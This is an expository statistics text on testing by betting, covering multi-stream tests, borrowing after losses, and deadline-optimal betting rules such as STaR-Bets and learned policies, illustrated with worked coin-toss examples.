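Whether it is better to multiply or average the evidence from several studies depends on how many of them have a real effect. Suppose 250 coins are tossed side by side, and a bettor on each always stakes half their capital on heads. On average, each toss of a coin with heads probability 0.75 adds 0.131 to the log of the product of the bettors' capital, and each toss of a fair coin subtracts 0.144, so the product tends to grow only if more than 52% of the coins are biased. If all of them are biased, the product usually passes the rejection threshold of 20 after one toss of each coin, while the average takes about 14 rounds. If only one is biased, the product shrinks towards zero, but the average still reaches 20 after about 65 rounds.

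Bharti, Pal and Sulam (2026), in *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing*, study this problem for bettors who have to learn their stakes. Their null is that every stream has mean zero. The usual test applies a Bonferroni correction and rejects when any stream's wealth reaches k/α, where k is the number of streams. The average wealth is always at least the largest wealth divided by k, so a test based on the average rejects no later than the Bonferroni test. They also propose a balanced test, which puts half the money on the product and half on the average.

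They derive upper bounds on the expected time to reject. With one informative stream among k, the bound for the product contains a term that grows like k log k, while the corresponding term for the average grows like log k. With signal in every stream, the part of the bound that depends on α falls like 1/k for the product but does not fall for the average. The balanced test comes close to the better of the two in both cases. The bound for the product also includes the time each stream's bettor needs to find the right stake, which adding streams does not remove.

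Bharti and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations with 250 streams at level 0.01. When very few streams had a nonzero mean, the product test had not rejected after 1,000 steps, while the average, Bonferroni and balanced tests rejected quickly and at nearly the same speed. When 30% of the streams had a nonzero mean, all of these tests took about 140 to 200 steps, and the product's wealth fell almost to zero before rising sharply. At 75%, the product and balanced tests rejected within about 50 steps, well ahead of the others.

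The same pattern appeared in a check of a medical image classifier for biased predictions on ten groups of images. Eight groups had a clear bias, and the product and balanced tests detected it first. After the predictions were corrected for all groups except one, the average and Bonferroni tests were fastest, with the balanced test close behind. An analyst who doesn't know how widespread an effect is can use the balanced test, because its wealth is always at least half that of the better rule.

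### Borrowing after a bad run

A bettor with 1/8 left may want to top her wealth back up to 1 with outside money. Doing this for free would be the forbidden restart described earlier, and it quickly raises the risk of a false rejection. With a fair coin, each attempt that starts at 1 has between a 2.9% and a 4.7% chance of reaching 20 before it falls to 1/8 or below. After 50 attempts, which take fewer than 1,000 tosses on average, the chance of at least one false rejection is between 77% and 91%.

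Wang and Ramdas work out how to account for money that a bettor borrows without interest. They define her gross wealth as everything she holds and her net wealth as that amount minus her debts. Under the null, her expected net wealth stays at 1, but her gross wealth rises whenever she borrows, so she can't compare gross wealth directly with the threshold of 20.

One solution is to divide gross wealth by 1 + L, where L is her expected total borrowing under the null. Suppose she plans to borrow 7/8 if the first three tosses are tails, and never again. A fair coin gives three tails with probability 1/8, so L is 7/64 and her gross wealth must reach 22.2 for her to reject. After three tails, her chance of rejecting within the 20 tosses is 0.43, compared with 0.07 without the loan. Her power over the whole test is 0.52. The loan works like insurance that pays 7/8 after three tails, and she pays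 the fair premium of 7/64 through the higher threshold.

She has to plan the loan in advance, because the premium applies even if she never borrows. Wang and Ramdas regard this as the method's main drawback. Her evidence depends on what she would have borrowed if the data had been different, and on what she may borrow later.

The alternative is to fix a lowest possible net wealth, m, and use

(net wealth − m)/(1 − m)

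as the evidence. With a credit limit of 7/8, m is −7/8. After three tails and the loan, she holds 1 and owes 7/8, so her evidence is 1/1.875 = 0.53. This is the same as starting with 1.875 and keeping 0.875 in cash for later, which makes borrowing another way to divide the stake among start dates. Wang and Ramdas prove a similar equivalence for a bettor who takes a series of loans, bets each one separately and saves the proceeds. Her evidence is the average of the e-values from the separate loans, weighted by their size. This method needs only a credit limit, but it is stricter than the first. Her net wealth must reach 36.6, whether or not she borrows.

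Neither method allows unlimited top-ups, because L would be infinite and net wealth would have no lower limit. A later version of the paper by Wang and Ramdas solves this with a threshold that rises with the total borrowed so far, ℓ. Let g(ℓ) be the gross wealth needed to reject, and suppose g(ℓ) − ℓ increases with ℓ. The probability of a false rejection is then at most

1 − (1 − 1/g(0)) × exp(−∫₀^∞ dℓ/g(ℓ)).

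For example, the threshold 40 + ℓ + 91ℓ² keeps this just below 0.05. A bettor who has borrowed nothing needs 40. If she borrows 7/8 each time, she needs about 110 after the first loan, 320 after the second and 7,000 after the tenth. Repayments must not reduce ℓ, because she could then sometimes pass the threshold by repaying her debts, without seeing new data.

Wang and Ramdas also show that a bettor who borrows to enlarge a single bet cannot raise her expected evidence under the alternative, once she rescales her net wealth properly. Over several rounds, borrowing can act like a larger stake. In one of their examples, a bettor borrows 1 before each of two tosses and bets half of what she holds on heads. If heads has probability 0.75, her expected evidence is 1.69, compared with 1.56 for someone who bets half without borrowing. But two tails leave her with no evidence, while the bettor who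 didn't borrow still has a quarter of her starting wealth.

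## Betting against a deadline

A deadline changes what the bettor needs her money for, whereas a reserve, a loan or a shared stake changes how much she has after a bad run. If the test must stop after 20 tosses, she only needs her wealth to reach 20 at some point by then. Anything above 20 is useless to her, and so is anything below 20 when the tosses run out. Fast growth is no longer quite the right aim, so the Kelly bet is no longer the best bet.

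### The most powerful rule for 20 tosses

There are 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible sequences of 20 tosses, all equally likely if the coin is fair. By Ville's inequality, no betting strategy can reject on more than 5% of them, which is 52,428 sequences. To maximize power, the bettor should choose the sequences that are most probable under the alternative. A sequence with h heads then has probability 0.75^h × 0.25^(20−h), which triples with each extra head, so she should choose those with the most heads. Replacing a chosen sequence with an unchosen one that has more heads would raise her power and leave the false-rejection probability unchanged. This is a case of the Neyman-Pearson lemma, by which the most powerful test rejects on the outcomes with the highest likelihood ratios.

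The 21,700 sequences with 15 or more heads have a total probability of 0.617 under the alternative. That leaves room for 30,728 of the 38,760 sequences with exactly 14 heads, which add 0.134. The power is therefore 0.75, compared with 0.53 for Kelly betting. *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (Clerico, Wegel and colleagues, 2026) proves that when the null and the alternative are each a single distribution, no e-process can have higher power by the deadline than this kind of rule.

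The Kelly bettor falls short because much of her expected wealth is either in runs that never reject or above the 20 units needed to reject. If the coin is fair, her expected wealth when the test ends is 1. Of this, 0.42 comes from the first 20 units in runs that reject, 0.11 from the excess over 20 in those runs, and 0.47 from runs that never reject. The most powerful rule puts nearly all of its expected wealth into the first 20 units of runs that reject, so it uses the full 5% false-rejection probability, while the Kelly bettor uses only 2.1%.

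### How bets reproduce the rule

The bettor can follow this rule and still have a valid test after every toss. As in the fifty-patient trial described earlier, her wealth is the probability under the null, given the tosses so far, that the rule will reject, divided by 0.05. It starts at 1, and it is a fair wealth process because the current probability is the average of its two possible values after the next toss. At each toss, she stakes the amount that will bring her wealth to its new value. A first head raises the probability of rejection from 5% to 7.3% and a first tail lowers it to 2.7%, so she stakes 0.46 on heads to bring her wealth to 1.46 or 0.54.

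(These figures spread the money for 14 heads evenly over all such sequences, with a random draw to settle a final count of 14. She can avoid the draw by listing the 30,728 sequences in advance, which changes the stakes slightly but not the power.)

Koning and van Meer show in *Anytime Validity is Free* (2025) that this construction works for any fixed-sample test. Their example tests a mean of 0 against a mean of 0.3, using 100 normal observations with standard deviation 1. The ordinary z-test has a power of 91%, and so do bets that follow it. A bettor who instead bets according to the likelihood ratio rejects the null by the deadline with probability 79% if she knows the true mean, and 47% if she has to estimate it as she goes.

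The deadline bettor gives up the chance to reject early. In the 20-toss coin test, a Kelly bettor facing a biased coin has a 35% chance of rejecting by toss 13, while the deadline bettor cannot reject before toss 14. For normal data, Clerico and colleagues point out that the best deadline test never rejects before the last observation, because that observation could always overturn the result.

An investigator who values early rejection needs a different objective. Clerico and colleagues value a rejection at toss t at e^(−t/T), where a small T means impatience. They derive a constant stake that is close to optimal when the threshold is far away. For the running coin with T = 20, this stake is 0.65, and it falls towards the Kelly stake of 0.5 as T grows. If T is below 7.6 tosses, the stake is so large that wealth shrinks in the long run. A bettor who uses such a stake accepts that many of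 her tests will never reject, in return for a better chance of rejecting soon.

### After a bad start

A Kelly bettor who opens with three tails must multiply her wealth by 160 to reach 20. Under the null, she can do this on at most 1/160 of the 131,072 possible sequences of the remaining 17 tosses, or 819 sequences. She can choose bets that succeed on all 154 sequences with at least 15 heads and on 665 of the 680 with exactly 14. Under the alternative, these 819 sequences have a total probability of 0.35. If she continues with Kelly bets instead, her chance of reaching 20 is 0.07.

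This table shows the same calculation for other openings. In each row, the bettor has used Kelly stakes so far and then either continues with them or switches to the best rule for the remaining tosses.

| Opening tails | Wealth | Power if she continues with Kelly | Power with the best rule | Next stake under the best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
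| 2 | 1/4 | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.72 |

The stake rises after each loss, which is the opposite of what a cautious gambler would do, but the test stays valid.

### The target or nothing

In 1974 Thomas Cover described every result that a bettor can achieve in a coin game of fixed length. *STaR-Bets* (Voráček and Orabona, 2025) uses one consequence of his work, which is that a bettor who plays the best possible strategy for a deadline finishes either at her target or with nothing.

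Suppose she has 15 with two tosses left. The Kelly bettor stakes half. If the toss is a tail, she has 7.5 and can't reach 20 even by doubling it on the last toss, so her chance of rejecting is 0.75. The deadline bettor stakes only 5. A head takes her to 20, and she stops. A tail leaves her with 10, which she stakes in full on the last toss. She fails only if both tosses are tails, so her chance of rejecting is 15/16.

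A bettor with money left over at the deadline could have sold it in advance, at its fair price under the null, and spent the proceeds on more ways to win. With a coin, the remainder may be too small to buy another winning sequence of flips. When every run ends at 0 or 20 and all the bets are fair, expected wealth is 20 × P(reject) = 1, so the false-rejection probability is exactly 0.05.

### Recalculating the target

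Counting sequences works for a coin but not for observations that take any value between 0 and 1 with an unknown distribution, so for those the bettor needs a rule of thumb. Voráček and Orabona propose that she recalculate her stake before each observation from d = log(1/(αW)), the log distance to the target when her wealth is W, and r, the number of observations left.

Their simplest version starts from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of bounded observations strays from its mean. Let the null be that the mean is m. For any number λ, the multiplier

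exp(λ(X − m) − λ²/8)

has an expected value of at most 1 under the null. The usual Hoeffding test fixes λ = √(8 log(1/α)/n) for all n observations and rejects if the final product is at least 1/α. With 20 tosses, λ is 1.09 and the multipliers are 1.49 for heads and 0.50 for tails, nearly the same as in Kelly betting on the running coin. The recalculating bettor instead uses

λ = √(8d/r),

and stops betting once she reaches the target.

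Voráček and Orabona prove that she rejects whenever the usual test does. Suppose she kept one value of λ for the rest of the test, and let A be the sum of the remaining values of X − m. She would reach the target at the end if λA − rλ²/8 ≥ d, which means

A ≥ d/λ + rλ/8.

The right-hand side is smallest at λ = √(8d/r), where it equals √(rd/2), so her rule always picks the λ that minimizes the total needed from the remaining data. At the start, this is the same λ as in the usual test. If she kept the old λ after an observation, the total needed over the whole test would not change, so recalculating λ can lower this total but cannot raise it.

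The improvement from recalculating can be small. At the start, both bettors need 15.47 heads out of 20, which in practice means 16. With that threshold, the usual test has a power of 0.41. After three tails, the constant bettor still needs 15.47 heads from the 17 tosses left, and the recalculating bettor needs 15.32. Further recalculations may bring the second number down to 15.

The guarantee also compares her only with a test based on the final product. If the first eight tosses are heads, a constant Hoeffding bettor who checks after every toss has already passed 20. The recalculating bettor has reduced her stakes as her wealth grew and has only 14.9. If the other 12 tosses are all tails, she never rejects.

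Hoeffding's bound assumes the largest possible variance, so for most data it is wasteful. The full STaR-Bets method (the name stands for "sequential target-recalculating") uses the ordinary multiplier 1 + λ(X − m) with

λ = √(2d/(rv)),

where v estimates the average of (X − m)² from past data. In simulations on Beta and Bernoulli data, it gave shorter confidence intervals than earlier betting methods. The theory is weaker than the simulations. Voráček and Orabona prove a near-optimal width for the version that doesn't recalculate, and they leave open how much recalculating helps. Their benchmark is also generous. At a one-sided level of 0.05 it allows a distance of 2.45 standard errors between the sample mean and the end of the interval, when the normal approximation needs only 1.64.

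### Following the final decision

Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas (2026), in *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data*, close this gap. They ask what the most powerful test would do if the data were normal, and copy its bets. Let p = αW be wealth as a fraction of the target. For normal data, p is the probability under the null that the final test will reject, and the bet that keeps it so is

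λ = φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/(p√(rv)),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and φ its density. They cap λ so that wealth can't go negative. The normal distribution only suggests the size of the bet, so the guarantee is exact for any bounded data.

For the coin, v is 1/4 and the stake as a fraction of wealth is λ/2. The formula comes close to the exact answer found by counting sequences:

| Rule | First stake, 20 tosses left | Stake with wealth 1/8 and 17 tosses left |
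|---|---|---|
| Kelly | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Exact most powerful rule | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| Target-recalculating | 0.55 | 0.77 |

Target-recalculating bets are too bold here, as Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas explain. With many small observations, those bets amount to a wager that the running total will touch a moving barrier before the deadline. Some paths touch the barrier early and then finish below the level at which the best final test would reject. Rejecting on those paths uses up false-rejection probability that would add more power on other paths.

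With independent data from one distribution, the new method's confidence intervals shrink to the same width as those from the normal approximation. In simulations, the new method's intervals were narrower than the STaR intervals for all nine distributions tested, once the sample was large enough.

### Ahead of schedule and behind it

Taga and colleagues treat the deadline as a control problem. The bettor's situation consists of the time and her log wealth, and she wants the highest probability of reaching the target. For the running coin, let V(t, w) be the best achievable probability of rejecting when she has wealth w after t tosses. It is 1 if w is at least 20, and 0 if w is below 20 at the deadline. Otherwise

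V(t, w) = max over f of [0.75 V(t + 1, w(1 + f)) + 0.25 V(t + 1, w(1 − f))].

If the true distribution is known, a computer can solve this by working backwards from the last toss. Taga and colleagues did so for a deadline of 100 observations, using data with a mean of 0.40 and a choice of three bets: half Kelly, Kelly or all-in. Against a null mean of 0.45, the best bet was Kelly when the bettor was roughly on schedule, half Kelly when ahead and all-in when behind. Against a null mean of 0.43, which is harder to reject, all-in was best over a larger region. At 0.41, half Kelly was never the best bet.

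Their theorem concerns the middle band. Let g* be the Kelly growth rate, and let Δ = rg* − d be the average amount by which Kelly betting would overshoot the target. Let B be the largest possible change in log wealth from one permitted bet.

- If Δ ≥ B√(8r log r), Kelly betting rejects by the deadline with probability at least 1 − 1/r.
- Consider a bettor who, over every stretch from now on, places at least a share ρ of her bets far enough from Kelly to lose ε of growth each time. If Δ ≤ ρεr − B√(8r log 2), she rejects with probability at most 1/2.

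The first part follows from Hoeffding's inequality, because Kelly betting fails only if log wealth ends at least Δ below its average. In the second part, the lost growth totals at least ρεr, so the bettor needs a lucky gain of at least ρεr − Δ, which is unlikely by Ville's inequality.

The theorem is very conservative for real tests. For the running coin at level 0.05, with stakes no larger than one half, the first part applies only with about 1,700 tosses or more, though Kelly betting already has a power of about 0.94 with 55. The second part is weaker still. The log distance at the start of that test is only 3, so with more than a few tosses the condition can hold only if ρε exceeds g*. The second part therefore rules out little except policies that lose money on average, and it does not rule out half Kelly. It is useful mainly for very distant targets. The example in the paper has 50,000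 tosses to go and works only if Δ is near 1,475, which for that coin puts the target about 2,640 log units away.

Taga and colleagues illustrate the case for betting boldly when behind with a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6, a bettor whose wealth is 1, and 20 tosses left. To reject the null in time, the bettor's log wealth must grow by an average of 0.15 per toss, but the Kelly stake of 0.2 yields an average of only 0.02. Reaching the required rate would take 92% heads at the Kelly stake, compared with 79% at a stake of 0.75. The bold bettor rejects with probability 0.13 and the Kelly bettor with probability 0.0009.

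The bold stake has a growth rate of −0.22, so it would be a very bad choice with unlimited tosses. It isn't the best choice for 20 tosses either, because the rule that rejects on 15 or more heads, and on most sequences with 14, has a power of 0.22 against this coin. A constant stake can't be reduced as wealth nears the target.

Their example of a bettor who is ahead uses a coin with heads probability 0.99, tested against a null of 0.2. She has five tosses left and needs to multiply her wealth by about 55. Three straight heads are enough whether she bets the full Kelly stake or three quarters of it. With the full stake, she loses nearly 99% of her wealth on a single tail and can't recover in time. With the smaller stake, she can still succeed with four heads and one tail. Her chance of success is 0.970 with the full stake and 0.999 with the smaller one.

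### A learned betting policy

The bettor doesn't know the true distribution, so she can't tell exactly how far ahead of or behind schedule she is. Taga and colleagues trained a neural network to choose her bets. Its inputs are 22 numbers computed from past data, including the distance to the threshold and the time remaining. It selects half the estimated Kelly bet, the full estimated bet or an almost all-in bet. They trained it once, by trial and error, on 500,000 simulated tests with random distributions, null means and deadlines, and rewarded it only for rejecting in time. The false-rejection guarantee holds however badly such a network learns.

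They tested it with a deadline of 100, a null mean of 0.45 and data with mean 0.40, on 5,000 simulated sequences from each of two distributions. In both cases it was more likely to reject by the deadline than the methods they compared it with, which included target-recalculating bets. It also gave the narrowest confidence intervals at the deadline in three other settings. Its choices resembled the computed maps, as it made Kelly bets when on schedule, smaller bets when ahead and all-in bets when behind or late. It was more cautious early in a test, when the estimated Kelly bet was least reliable.

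A much simpler policy was competitive with the network, though the network usually did better. The policy starts with the estimated Kelly bet and switches to all-in bets at random, more often as the deadline approaches. Dividing the money among six versions of this schedule lowers log wealth by at most log 6, or about 1.8, compared with the best of them. The network's training and test data both came from Beta distributions and mixtures of them, so its advantage on other kinds of data is unknown. The target-recalculating rule was designed for one-sided tests, so Taga and colleagues had to adapt it to their two-sided ones.

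### What bold betting costs

How much the bettor needs to know depends on the problem. For the coin, the most powerful rule is the same for every bias towards heads, so confusing a heads probability of 0.6 with one of 0.75 does no harm, though the same mistake can ruin a Kelly bettor. If she doesn't know which way the coin leans, she can split the significance level between the two sides, but her power against a heads probability of 0.75 then drops from 0.75 to 0.64. Policies that compare wealth with a schedule require more knowledge, because the schedule depends on the effect size and the spread of the data. A bettor who overestimates the effect will think she is on schedule when she is behind, and will start betting boldly too late.

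Bold betting also makes total loss much more likely. After three opening tails, the best rule leaves a bettor with nothing in 65% of tests on a biased coin. The most likely result of the remaining 17 tosses is 13 heads, one fewer than she needs. A bettor who had stayed with Kelly would finish with 1.52 after the same tosses in almost any order.

If someone extends the deadline by 20 tosses, the bettor who has 1.52 rejects with probability 0.67 by continuing with Kelly bets, and 0.81 by using the most powerful rule for the new deadline. The bettor who has nothing can't reject because, as Koning and van Meer note, she would have to run any further test at a significance level of zero.

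It therefore matters when the deadline bettor learns of the extension. If she learns of it after ten tosses with seven heads, she has 2.95, more than the Kelly bettor's 2.14, and can make a new plan. If she learns of it after the last planned toss, she has nothing left to bet.

A bettor who thinks the test might be extended can hold back some of her money. Suppose she keeps 0.25 and spends the other 0.75 on the most powerful rule it can buy that pays 19.75 when it rejects. Her power in 20 tosses is then 0.70 instead of 0.75. If she fails to reject and then gets 20 more tosses, the 0.25 gives her a 0.51 chance of rejecting.
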